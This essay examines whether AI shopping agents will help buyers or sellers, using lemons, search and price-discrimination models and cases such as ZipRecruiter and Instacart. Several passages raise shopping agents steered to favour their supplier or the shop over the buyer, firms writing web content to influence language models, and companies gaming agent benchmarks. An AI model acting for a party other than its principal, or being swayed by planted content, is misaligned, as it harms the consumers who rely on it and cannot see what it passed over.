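# Whether AI will shift the balance of information and capability between sellers and buyers

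## Why sellers usually know more than buyers

In most consumer trades, the seller knows more than the buyer about what is on sale. A mechanic knows whether the old brake pads would have lasted another year, and a landlord knows whether the flat is damp. Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a trade knows something relevant that the other does not. Observers disagree about whether artificial intelligence would narrow or widen this gap. Software that reads contracts, compares offers and haggles might give buyers much of what they lack, but sellers can use the same technology to tailor prices and sales pitches to each buyer. Most of the gain might also go to the company that runs the buyer's AI assistant, rather than to buyers or sellers.

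Sellers have other advantages besides knowledge, and AI may not affect them all equally. Information covers quality, cost and terms, such as what is wrong with a car, how little the dealer paid for it and which fees the contract allows. Capability is separate, because an estate agent will get more out of a house survey than a first-time buyer who has the same survey. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses home buying as its example of this "experience asymmetry", since a household buys perhaps once a decade and the professionals deal every day. Firms can also hire help on a scale that no household can. The US Federal Trade Commission looked into eight pricing consultants and found that they worked with more than 250 clients, according to The American Prospect (2025). Their services included individually targeted prices and tools that change the order in which a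 shopper sees products.

Sellers can influence a buyer's choice even when the buyer knows everything relevant. In Fortune (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller give the example of Cinnabon, which sells unhealthy, 880-calorie cinnamon rolls. They say the company placed its bakeries in airports and shopping malls, where people with time to spare would smell the rolls. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, describes a case that didn't involve temptation. A Forbes writer subscribed to the New York Times online in 2017 and found a month later that he could cancel only by telephone. He never called, and the payments stopped only when his credit card was stolen and he had to cancel it. He already knew what he was paying and that he no longer wanted the subscription, so a tool for checking sellers' claims would not have helped him, but one that could make the call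 might have saved him money. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, cites a large literature on how firms manipulate people into paying more.

### The market for lemons

Akerlof's 1970 paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*, had already shown that an information gap can damage a market even without temptation or inertia. "Lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be faulty. The example here follows his, with larger numbers.

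Suppose each used car is worth some amount q to its owner, and that q runs evenly from $0 to $1,000 across all the cars, so that as many are worth between 100 and 200 as between 800 and 900. To a buyer every car is worth half as much again, 1.5q. Owners know the q of their own car. Buyers know only the range. If buyers could see q as well, every car would change hands at some price between q and 1.5q, and the average sale would create $250 of value for the two sides to share. (Economists call the buyer's share, what the car is worth to the buyer minus the price, consumer surplus.)

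Now suppose buyers can't see q, and the price p is at most 1,000. Owners sell only if their car is worth no more than p to them, so the cars on offer are worth between 0 and p to their owners, and p/2 on average. To buyers, the average car on offer is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is a quarter less than they pay. A higher price brings out better cars, but buyers then pay more for the bad ones too, and the shortfall stays at a quarter of the price. Above 1,000 there are no better cars left to bring out, so the average car stays worth 750 to buyers however much they pay.

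Imagine buyers who start at $1,000 and, after each disappointment, cut their offer to what the average car on sale turned out to be worth to them:

| Price offered | Share of owners willing to sell | Average worth to those owners | Average worth to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | $500 | $750 |
| $750 | 75% | $375 | $563 |
| $563 | 56% | $281 | $422 |
| $422 | 42% | $211 | $316 |

Each price cut leads the owners of the best remaining cars to withdraw them, which justifies another cut, and the price keeps falling toward zero. No car sells, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

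The damage in this example comes from owners knowing what their cars are worth and acting on it, even though nobody lies. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value an unknown car at 500, buyers would value it at 750, and every car could sell at 600. The extent of the damage depends on how much more the cars are worth to buyers than to owners. If they were worth at least twice as much to buyers, every car could sell at 1,000. Real used-car markets function partly because buyers value the cars sufficiently more than owners do, and partly because buyers can find out some things for themselves and various institutions find out others for them. The hopeful case for AI begins with cheaper checking, which would let buyers find out more for themselves.

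### What a buyer can judge, and when

How much buyers can find out depends on the good. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before paying, and experience goods, whose quality they can judge only through use. A desk is a search good for most purposes, since buyers can see its size, colour and price. A restaurant meal is an experience good. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example. If the mechanic replaces a part that had nothing wrong with it, the car runs just as well as if the part had been about to fail, so the customer cannot tell whether the repair was needed.

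The labels fit features better than whole products. In a used car, the paint is a search feature and the comfort of the seats on a long drive is an experience feature, while the previous owner's claim to have changed the oil on time may stay a matter of faith for years. A feature's label can also change when the feature becomes easier or harder to check. Mileage was once close to a matter of faith, because sellers could wind the odometer back. Cato Unbound's *The End of Asymmetric Information* (2015) recounts how that ended in the United States. A 1972 law made tampering a federal crime, and a 1986 law made sellers record the reading on the car's title at every transfer, so nobody could wind it back past the reading at the last recorded sale. Many states now also take a reading at yearly inspections, and a buyer can look up the mileage by ordering the car's history.

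### Substitutes for checking, and their price

That record is one of several arrangements that spare the buyer from verification, which means spending time or money to check whether a seller's claim is true. A warranty moves the loss from a defect back to the seller, who knows more about the product. Promising a year of free repairs has little expected cost for a car owner who trusts the gearbox but a high one for the owner of a lemon, so the offer is evidence of the car's quality. Buyers pay for the warranty through a higher price, and some drive harder once they have it. Warranties are also nearly useless for credence goods, because a customer who never learns that a repair was unnecessary never makes a claim.

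Brands depend on repeat business. A chain with a reputation to protect has a reason not to cheat even a one-time customer, since others may hear of it. Buyers pay a premium for the brand, and that premium can last long after any difference in quality has disappeared. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) studied products, including headache remedies, that are physically the same under the national label and the shop's own. It found that shoppers with expert knowledge were less inclined to pay extra for the national brand. Other shoppers pay much of the premium because they don't know the products are the same.

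Certification lets one inspector do the work for thousands of buyers. But the result tends to be a coarse pass or fail, the seller often pays the inspector, and a certificate that is required to trade keeps competitors out. Reviews pool the experience of past customers. Fodor's, retelling an essay from The Economist, credits years of bad reviews with shrinking a notorious chain of tourist restaurants in London and improving the branches that survived. Reviews are free to read, but somebody has to write them, and sellers have good reason to write some themselves. Slate complained of "information mafias" of bloggers, career reviewers and forum moderators with agendas of their own. Reviews are also limited by what reviewers can judge. Diners can judge the soup and patients can judge a surgeon's manners, but patients can hardly judge whether the operation was necessary.

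Buyers can hire an expert, such as a broker or a buyer's estate agent, who supplies capability as well as information. As Shahidi and colleagues note, these experts often charge a percentage of the transaction, which makes them affordable mainly for large purchases and gives an agent hired to lower the price a reason to let it rise.

Besides punishing fraud, consumer law can set minimum standards for quality. If a roadworthiness rule in the lemons example bars every car worth less than $500 to its owner, all the remaining owners will sell at a price of $1,000. Their cars are worth $1,125 on average to buyers, so trade revives without buyers inspecting anything. But inspections need funding, and people who would gladly have bought a bad car at an honest price no longer can. Rules that only require sellers to disclose information have a poorer reputation. *Broadening Consumer Law* (Van Loo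 2019) reviews the criticism. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure has failed, partly because people ignore or misuse the information. Lauren Willis found that when regulators switch a harmful fee off by default, firms talk customers into switching it back on. Van Loo thinks well-designed rules can still lower prices. In both of these failures, though, buyers had the information or protection but lacked the patience to use it or the ability to resist the firm's persuasion.

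### How large the problem is

The Economist's October 2025 essay reported one researcher's estimate that 25% of American consumer spending goes on products with severe information asymmetry, down five percentage points since 2000. The fall gives some support to the view that technology helps buyers, but the figure depends heavily on how "severe" is defined. It also measures exposure rather than waste, because spending on doctors, mechanics and insurers counts even when buyers get good value.

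The best source on consumers' losses is a British survey commissioned by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition and consumer regulator. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) estimates that problems with purchases cost consumers £71.2 billion in the year to April/May 2024, with a margin of error from £58.1 billion to £89.3 billion. That is about 2.5% of GDP, the same share that The Economist gave for British consumers' losses. About 72% of consumers had at least one problem. The median loss was £32, ranging from £7 for personal care to £747 for real estate services.

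Not all of this is due to asymmetry. The total includes the value of the time people spent sorting problems out, and the sector with the most widespread trouble was public transport, where respondents complained of strikes and late trains. Poor quality accounted for about a third of the incidents, and some of that must have surprised the seller too. The total also leaves out problems that respondents didn't notice, as often happens with credence goods. CTSI, the British trading standards institute, thinks the true scale is "likely to be significantly underestimated" because respondents could report only what they had noticed.

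Van Loo's estimate for the United States is larger and rougher. He combines studies of single markets, from cellphones to food and insurance, to estimate how much more people pay because firms deceive them or exploit their mistakes. The total is plausibly more than a trillion dollars a year, compared with consumer spending of about $14 trillion in 2018. He calls the evidence preliminary, and extending scattered studies to a whole economy leaves a lot of room for error. His measure includes buyers who overpay and never complain, whom the British measure mostly misses. Neither measure covers the loss in Akerlof's example, because it comes from sales that never take place and there is nobody to survey about them.

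### Software that shops

Many of the remedies above rely on someone else to do the buyer's checking, and software can now do some of it. A buyer's agent here means an AI system that searches, checks, negotiates or buys on a consumer's behalf. The consumer is its principal, the person it is meant to act for. Alignment concerns how far the agent pursues what its principal wants, including when someone else would gain if it did not.

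An AI shopping agent can be an adviser, which recommends products and leaves the choice to the person, or a delegate, which chooses or acts itself. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) classifies agents by who selects the product, so an agent that picks one toaster and asks permission to buy it counts as a delegate. Amazon's Rufus, introduced in 2024, answers questions and suggests alternatives, and ChatGPT's shopping research writes buying guides on request; both are advisers. The same product can also do both jobs. Alexa for Shopping gives advice, fills the basket and handles routine purchases, and Meta's Muse will research a product and, with the user's approval, pay for it.

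An AI adviser leaves the decision to a person, who may catch a bad or biased recommendation but is still open to everything that sways human shoppers. In a model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant shows each consumer the two products that are best for them. Some consumers still end up worse off than they would without the assistant, because they focus on the price difference between the two products and give up more in quality than they save. A delegate that chooses for the buyer avoids this particular mistake, but it also removes the buyer's chance to notice that something is wrong.

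Who supplies the agent matters too. A user-controlled agent goes with the consumer from shop to shop, while a platform-provided agent comes from the shop or marketplace. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bring-your-own" and "bowling-shoe" agents, the latter after the shoes that bowling alleys lend. A platform-provided agent needs no setup and has the best access to the shop's own data, but the shop can use it to steer the buyer to whatever earns the shop the most. A user-controlled agent can compare across shops if they allow it access. The user's control is limited, though, because hardly anyone will build their own model, and the company that supplies the agent has to earn money somehow. Some platform-provided agents also buy from other shops. Amazon's Buy for Me completes purchases from outside merchants, and the programme behind it lists more than 100 million products from over 400,000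 of them.

There is better data on people using AI for shopping advice than on people delegating shopping to it. On Cyber Monday 2026, the biggest online shopping day of the year in the US, visits to US retail sites from AI services were up 91% from the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). They were up 1,373% over two years, which implies that traffic grew nearly eightfold in the first year and that growth has slowed since. Visitors who came from an AI service were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier.

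Adobe, which sells analytics and AI software to retailers, counts shoppers who took a chatbot's advice and then clicked a link to look for themselves. The release does not give their number, their share of all visits, or how many purchases an agent made on its own. Their higher rate of buying may only mean that people consult a chatbot when they have already decided to spend, and it does not show whether they paid less or chose better. There is less evidence about AI agents that buy on a shopper's behalf, and it is less favorable. *New study reveals how AI is reshaping how people shop online* (Cawley, 2026) reported in August that agentic AI was not yet increasing purchases and that shoppers still did not trust AI enough.

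Even rapid growth in buyers' use of AI agents would be weak evidence that buyers were catching up with sellers. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people use an agent either to make better decisions than they would alone or to make decisions that are about as good, or even somewhat worse, with far less effort. A shopper who mainly wants to save effort may be satisfied with an agent that doesn't reduce the seller's advantage.

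## The case that AI gives buyers back the power to check

Buyers and sellers have to find out prices, haggle, write contracts and make sure the other side keeps them. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that they explain a good deal about how people organise business, including why firms exist. In a recent chapter, Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents could do much of this work for almost nothing. They see large possible gains for buyers, but leave the net effect on welfare as a question for evidence. One of the five authors works at Amazon, though the chapter gives the authors' own views rather than the company's. An October 2025 essay in The Economist was also hopeful.

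### From cheap checks to better products

The argument begins with the claim that AI agents make checking easier. Someone who needs a plumber might ring three and hire whoever sounds competent. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once, read all the reviews and look for contradictions between sources, because its time has no better use. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on searches that no person would have started. Few buyers would spend an hour on a check that saves them $10, but the check becomes worthwhile if an agent can do it for a few cents of computing.

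Cheap software could also close the gap in experience between home buyers and the professionals they negotiate with. An AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions would give each user, in the chapter's words, "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". But the agent has that experience only if somebody recorded the transactions and let the agent's maker use them, and firms seldom publish the prices they agree in private.

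Shahidi and colleagues think agents could do the most good in markets where firms profit from people's biases, such as phone contracts, where many customers choose a plan that doesn't fit their usage. Software could work out the cheapest plan from last year's bills. A rational agent would also ignore advertising that contains no information and the countdown timers that hotel websites use to hurry people. Whether today's software is that rational needs to be tested, and Shahidi and colleagues note that firms have already begun to write web content designed to influence language models.

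Agents can also haggle for longer than people can. In the textbook model of bargaining, buyer and seller take turns making offers on how to split a gain, and each round of delay reduces its value to both of them. Suppose the seller makes the first offer. If each round reduces the value by 10% for a busy buyer and only 2% for the seller, the buyer ends up with about 15% of the gain. If the reduction is 2% for both, the buyer gets just under half. An agent saves the buyer the time spent haggling, but the buyer still has to wait for the item, so someone whose boiler fails in January is still in a hurry. When the buyer can plan ahead, the agent can start early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating with many landlords at once in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

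If all this works, sellers would earn more by improving their products than by promoting them, because buyers' software would direct spending to whatever was better. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, a theoretical paper from March 2026, helps show what has to change by distinguishing search that takes less effort from search that reveals more. An agent that answers a question about a restaurant without a phone call makes search easier. An agent that warns a diner of a problem they would otherwise discover only when the food arrived makes search more informative, and in effect turns an experience feature into a search feature. Agents can also gather and summarise what earlier customers found, so a kitchen that improves would not have to wait years for its reputation to catch up.

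### The lemons market with checking

Akerlof's example shows roughly how much cheap checking could be worth. In it, a car worth q to its owner, anywhere from $0 to $1,000, is worth 1.5q to a buyer. Suppose anyone can pay c to establish a car's q beyond doubt, and the buyer and owner agree in advance on a price that depends on the result.

A sale creates 0.5q of value and the check costs c, so both sides can gain whenever q is more than 2c. One fair agreement is for the buyer to pay for the check and then pay the owner 1.25q − c/2, which splits the net gain equally. With a $200 check, a car worth $800 to its owner sells for $900. The buyer spends $1,100 in total on a car worth $1,200 to them, and each side is $100 better off. The owner of a $300 car would get only $275 under the same formula, so they turn it down before anyone pays for a check.

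| Cost of a check | Cars that sell | Net gain, averaged over all cars |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | none | $0 |
| $200 | 60% | $90 |
| $20 | 96% | $230 |
| $0 | 100% | $250 |

When a check costs $200, most cars sell, but the market still loses nearly two thirds of the possible gain, partly because the checks are expensive. At $20, it loses less than a tenth.

Agreeing on the pricing rule before the check matters because the buyer can't recover the $200 afterwards. If the two sides haggled after the check, the owner could hold out for nearly everything the car was worth to the buyer. A buyer who expected that would not pay for the check.

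Owners of good cars also have reason to want them checked. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, found that certification "unravels from the top down". The owners of the best cars lose most from being taken for average, so they certify first. That lowers the average among the remaining cars, so the owners of the next-best cars have reason to certify too. In this example, the process stops at cars worth 2c, and cheaper cars stay unsold. Sellers might also pay for buyers' checks. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) notes that an AI agent's inspections are countable computing steps with a known cost, which a firm could cover. In its model, cheaper inspection leaves both consumers and sellers better off.

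The example assumes a perfect check. Software can read a service history for almost nothing, but somebody still has to look under the bonnet, and c has barely changed for that part.

### What informed shoppers do for everyone else

Checking by some buyers might also help those who never check. The standard account is Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980), in which stores sell the same item to two kinds of shopper. Informed shoppers know every price and go to the cheapest store. Uninformed shoppers pick a store at random and buy if the price is no higher than they are willing to pay.

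Every store would charge r, the most a shopper will pay, if no shoppers were informed, and competition would push the price down to cost if all of them were. With a mixture, no single price can last. When all stores charge the same price, one of them can charge slightly less and win all the informed shoppers. But once prices are low enough, a store does better to charge r and sell only to uninformed shoppers. Stores therefore vary their prices unpredictably, which is Varian's explanation for sales.

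*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out a version with a fixed number of stores, n. Suppose the stores have no costs and a share λ of shoppers is informed. A store that charges r sells only to its portion of the uninformed, so it earns r(1−λ)/n per shopper in the market. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing behaviour given what the others do, every price a store uses must earn it that same amount, or it would drop the less profitable ones. All n stores together then earn (1−λ)r per shopper, which is also the average price paid because they have no costs. If half of shoppers are informed, the average price is half of r.

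To see what each group pays, take two stores and let F(p) be the chance that a store charges less than p. A store charging p always sells to half of the uninformed, and it also gets the informed if its rival charges more. Its earnings must match what it would get by charging r:

p × [λ(1 − F(p)) + (1−λ)/2] = r(1−λ)/2

Solving for F(p) and averaging over the prices it implies, uninformed shoppers pay

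r × (1−λ)/(2λ) × ln[(1+λ)/(1−λ)]

What the informed pay then follows from the overall average. With r at $100:

| Informed share | Informed shoppers pay | Uninformed shoppers pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $76 | $81 | $80 |
| 50% | $45 | $55 | $50 |
| 80% | $18 | $27 | $20 |

When more shoppers compare prices, the uninformed gain almost as much as the informed. If the informed share rises from 20% to 80%, someone who never compares prices saves $54. A shopper who becomes informed when half of the others already are saves only about $10 by doing so.

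Too few shoppers get informed because most of the benefit goes to other people, and a fall in the cost of getting informed can have a large effect. With two stores, getting informed never saves a shopper much more than $10. If it takes $20 worth of time, nobody does it and everybody pays $100. At a cost of $5, Armstrong finds a stable outcome in which about 95% of shoppers are informed and each spends around $10 in total, including that cost. A $15 fall in the cost can thus save each shopper about $90. But everybody could still end up paying $100, because when nobody is informed, all stores charge the same price and there is nothing to find out. Getting informed is not worth $5 until roughly 18% of shoppers have done it. An assistant that came free with a phone might push the informed share above 18%, since people would have it for other reasons.

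The model has done fairly well in tests. In *An experimental study of price dispersion* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2006), people set prices for computerised shoppers, and Armstrong reports that the results came quite close to the model's predictions. He also cites a 2002 study by Brown and Goolsbee, which found that price differences widened and then narrowed as comparison websites spread. The model predicts this pattern, because prices differ only when the market has both kinds of shopper.

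Its assumptions are strong, though. The number of stores is fixed, and new ones would change who gains. With half of shoppers informed and four stores instead of two, the informed pay about $35 and the uninformed about $65, while the average stays at $50. Each store must also charge everyone the same price. If stores could tell the groups apart, say by quoting one price to software and another at the till, the informed would pay only the store's cost and the uninformed would pay $100, however many informed shoppers there were. Finally, stores must compete rather than collude, and must not change their tactics. In an experiment by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2017), a larger share of savvy buyers did not lower prices, because sellers could vary how they presented their offers.

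Varian's informed shoppers also know only prices, and knowing which product suits you can have the opposite effect. Armstrong gives an example with two sellers, where each product has an even chance of suiting any buyer. Scaling up his numbers, a suitable product is worth $200 and an unsuitable one nothing. If no buyer can tell in advance which products are suitable, both look like the same $100 gamble. Buyers take the cheaper one, competition pushes the price down to cost, which is zero here, and buyers come out $100 ahead on average. If all buyers can tell, half of them find that only one product suits them, so each seller has customers who won't switch over price. Fewer people buy the wrong product, which raises the total gain from $100 to $150 per buyer, but sellers take $100 of that and buyers keep only $50.

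A good shopping agent would report both a product's price and how well it fits the buyer, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger. Shahidi and colleagues concede that better matching could keep prices high and far apart. In the model by Guo and colleagues, buyers' gains from using an agent can reverse once firms adjust their prices.

### Why an agent might be faithful

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the agent works for the buyer. Human agents are expensive because good ones are scarce and clients pay them well to try hard. Software has no use for money, so it has no commission of its own to earn. A company can copy it at almost no cost, so skilled agents need not be scarce. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that AI agents will command less of a premium than human ones, with one exception. If an agent does better with more computing power, its price may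 rise with the stakes, and the buyer of a house would pay more than the buyer of a kettle.

The company behind the agent does want money, and the authors expect that some agents will be free and carry advertising. Optimists reply that buyers want a faithful agent and will leave an unfaithful one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this idea that doesn't require any single company to have good intentions. Its example is a doctor who can consult several AI models, each made by a drug company that wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drugs.

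Suppose the doctor tests all the models and uses only the one that serves her patients best. Any company could bring about the faithful outcome by releasing a perfectly faithful model, because she would switch to it if the best existing model fell short. If no company does so in equilibrium, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the faithful one. One company's extra sales are another's lost sales, so averaging the companies' interests makes their biases roughly cancel and leaves mainly the patients' welfare. The current outcome must therefore be about as good for patients as a faithful model would be, falling short by at most twice the amount by which the biases fail to cancel.

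The argument depends mostly on the biases cancelling out. Drug makers are biased in different directions, but if every shopping assistant earned more when its users spent more, all the biases would point the same way and averaging would not remove them. The proof also assumes that the user can tell which model is best for her.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, extends the result to many users with different wants. It finds that competition can still serve every user well if companies tailor their models to each one. Tailoring therefore protects buyers in this setting, though it is usually thought to favor sellers. If each company must offer one model to everybody, the market can settle on models that tell users almost nothing useful, because a company may hold back information from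 everyone to avoid what some users would do with it.

### What the agent and the buyer each need to know

Shahidi and colleagues admit that an agent can't serve buyers without knowing what they want. People can't fully state their preferences, and software may misread what they do state. The problem grows with the number of things the person cares about. A home seller who wants a high price and a quick sale only has to explain how to trade one off against the other. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and a dozen other things, and small errors can add up to the wrong house. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents more readily where preferences are simple. In housing, that favours the seller, which counts against the argument that AI helps buyers. Agents should do better for a buyer who wants a particular dishwasher at the lowest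 delivered price.

Agents might learn some preferences by observation. The paper gives the example of an assistant noticing that a buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks. It also proposes that agents learn when to stop and ask, which would limit the damage from a wrong guess but save the buyer less effort.

The buyer has to judge whether the agent did a good job. Buyers see the toaster that arrived but not the better one the agent passed over, so an agent's service is partly a credence good. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, but acknowledge that companies may game the benchmarks.

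An experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, suggests that buyers are not very good at judging when to rely on AI. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little over the rounds. A label showing each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in their number. But even participants who saw full information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they lost about 20% compared with delegating everything.

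That is a problem for the claim that competition selects faithful agents. Companies will compete on what buyers can see, and in this experiment buyers could see little without a label. Independent testers could provide one, but who pays them affects what they reveal. Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that certifiers paid by buyers have a reason to limit transparency, because demand for inspections stays higher when quality is hard to see. Stahl and Strausz prefer that sellers pay wherever transparency benefits society. For shopping agents, the companies making them would then pay for the tests, and buyers would have to trust the testers to be honest about their own clients.

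## The case that AI extends the sellers' advantage

Varian's informed shoppers lower prices for everyone else only while stores can't tell who is informed. Apart from haggling and student discounts, most shops have never known their customers well enough to charge them different prices. Economists who expect AI to favour sellers think this is changing and that sellers will also get better at persuading people to buy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 warning by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI and data let companies capture a larger share of consumer surplus.

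### Why sellers might gain more from the same tools

Much of the argument predates today's AI. In 1999, the law professors Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar concluded that because people make predictable mistakes, "others will exploit those tendencies for gain" (quoted in Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*). Competition makes this hard to avoid, because a company that leaves a mistake unexploited loses sales to one that doesn't. A firm that tries many prices and packages and keeps whatever sells best will end up relying on its customers' mistakes, even if nobody there intends it or knows which mistakes they are.

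Ryan Calo, another law professor, argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that online commerce makes this easier. A supermarket has to choose one layout for all its customers, but a website can record what each visitor does and change its layout for their next visit. An app can also reach people at home at midnight. The seller can therefore look for the mistakes a particular person makes and the times when they make them.

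Sellers can also run far more experiments than buyers can. An online shop where 5% of visitors buy something must show the old and new versions of a page to about 30,000 visitors each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one raises this to 5.5%. A large retailer may get that many visitors in a few hours, while a household that buys a sofa every ten years learns very little from its own experience. Sellers also have more to gain from each improvement. One worth 10 cents an order brings $1 million a year to a retailer with 10 million orders, but a family that places 200 orders would save only $20 by blocking it.

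Customers supply much of the data themselves when they join loyalty schemes. Dayen (2025) reports in The American Prospect that the grocery chain Kroger compiled a 62-page profile of a single customer. He also reports that the average McDonald's customer goes from 10.5 visits a year to 26 after downloading the chain's app. Some of those people probably downloaded the app because they already planned to visit more often, so the app didn't cause the whole increase.

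Comparing a retailer with a single household somewhat overstates the sellers' advantage, because a company that makes a shopping agent for 10 million people can also pool their data and run experiments. Saving each user $20 a year would be worth $200 million in total. Sellers keep their advantage of scale if buyers shop without such an agent, or if the agent's maker earns nothing by saving its users money.

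### What a seller gains by knowing what each buyer would pay

A buyer's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for an item. Personalised pricing means charging people different prices according to what the seller knows or infers about them. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015), by Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris, shows that a seller who knows more about willingness to pay does not necessarily leave buyers worse off.

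Suppose a seller has six possible buyers and an item that costs nothing to make. Two of the buyers would pay at most $1, two would pay at most $2 and two would pay at most $3. If the seller must charge everyone the same, a price of $1 brings in $6 from six sales, $2 brings in $8 from four, and $3 brings in $6 from two. The seller therefore charges $2 and makes an average profit of 4/3 of a dollar across the six buyers. The two $3 buyers each pay $1 less than they were willing to, so average consumer surplus is 1/3 of a dollar, and the two $1 buyers don't buy.

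If the seller knows exactly what everyone would pay, it charges each buyer that amount. All six get the item, which is better for the economy as a whole, but the seller takes the entire $12 as profit, an average of $2 per buyer, and consumer surplus is zero.

Now suppose the data is rougher and only sorts the buyers into two groups. Group A contains both $1 buyers, one $2 buyer and one $3 buyer. Group B contains the other $2 buyer and the other $3 buyer. In group A, the seller earns $4 whether it charges $1 or $2, so it may as well charge $1. (With one more $1 buyer in the group, charging $1 would earn more.) In group B, the best price is $2, which also earns $4. The seller makes $8 in total, the same as with a single price. But everyone now gets the item, and the buyers' combined gain is $4 instead of $2.

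| What the seller knows | Prices | Profit per buyer | Consumer surplus per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $2 for everyone | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Each buyer's willingness to pay | $1, $2 or $3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only whether a buyer is in group A or B | $1 in A, $2 in B | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Buyers do well in the last row because the seller can't tell the $2 and $3 buyers in group A from the people who can't pay much, so it cuts the price for the whole group.

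Bergemann, Brooks and Morris generalize this example, proving that, depending on how data sorts the buyers, the two sides can end up with any split in which the seller earns at least its single-price profit, buyers don't lose money on average, and the total is no more than the items are worth. One possible split leaves buyers with nothing while the seller earns only 4/3, so data can also hurt buyers without helping the seller. The outcome for buyers depends on who controls the sorting. A seller free to choose would pick the finest sorting it could get, so somebody working for buyers would have to arrange groups like A and B.

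### Personalised prices in practice

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra report a field test of personalised pricing with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to advertise jobs. The company first quoted random prices to several thousand new customers and recorded who signed up. Dubé and Misra then used machine learning to estimate how willingness to pay varied with the details customers had entered when they registered. Finally, they tested the resulting personalised prices on another set of customers.

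They found that personalised prices raised profit by 19% and cut total consumer surplus by 23% compared with the best single price. Yet more than 60% of customers got a lower price. The minority who valued the service highly lost more in total than the majority gained. Many in the majority gained little because they barely wanted the service even at the lower price.

ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month, and the researchers estimated that the most profitable single price was roughly three times that. A personalised price could therefore count as lower in the study and still be well above what the company used to charge. Moving everyone to the most profitable single price would have raised profit by 55%, far more than personalisation then added. The company therefore gained most from learning that it could charge all its customers more, and a law against personalised prices would not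 stop a seller from learning that. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so the result may not carry over to households.

ZipRecruiter used only what customers had typed into a form, but other sellers have richer data. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work by Benjamin Shiller showing that browsing history alone is a good predictor of how much a customer is willing to pay, and warns that a faithful shopping agent could also reveal that amount.

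It is harder to find out how many consumer businesses do this. The Federal Trade Commission's study of pricing consultants showed that the tools were on sale. In one example from Dayen, a customer who clicks on fast shipping reveals that they are in a hurry and would probably accept a higher price. But the agency published only preliminary summaries, days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and had not finished the study by the end of that year. The summaries covered what consultants offered rather than what shoppers paid.

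The best-documented recent case is the grocery delivery company Instacart. According to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, some Instacart users paid up to 23% more than others for the same product, in the same store and at the same time. The centre estimates that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. Instacart said that it assigned the prices at random and didn't use personal data, and it ended the tests in December 2025. If the prices were random, a family would get the low price as often as the high one, and would lose $1,200 only if it was unlucky all year. Still, ZipRecruiter's experiment also began with random prices, because a seller needs to see how different people respond before it can personalise prices.

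Other cases are just as hard to interpret. In the summer of 2025, Delta told investors that AI would price up to 20% of its flights by the end of the year. Its supplier Fetcherr advertised revenue gains of more than 10%. After an outcry, Delta said it would not use personal data to target customers. Fares could rise even if that is true, because software that reacts quickly to demand can raise them without knowing who is buying. A reporter at the news site SFGate found stronger evidence of sellers using information about the buyer. Hotel booking sites quoted him $829 a night when he used a San Francisco internet address, and over $500 less when he appeared to be in Phoenix or Kansas City.

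A seller who charges people different amounts has good reason to hide it, so the shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare. Some companies have admitted to it when they had to. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, who campaigned for a California ban in 2025, told Dayen that the bill's opponents openly said they were already pricing this way.

### Rival sellers, and buyers who choose what to reveal

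The six-buyer example has only one seller. Personalised pricing can work very differently when sellers compete for each customer, as Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (1988).

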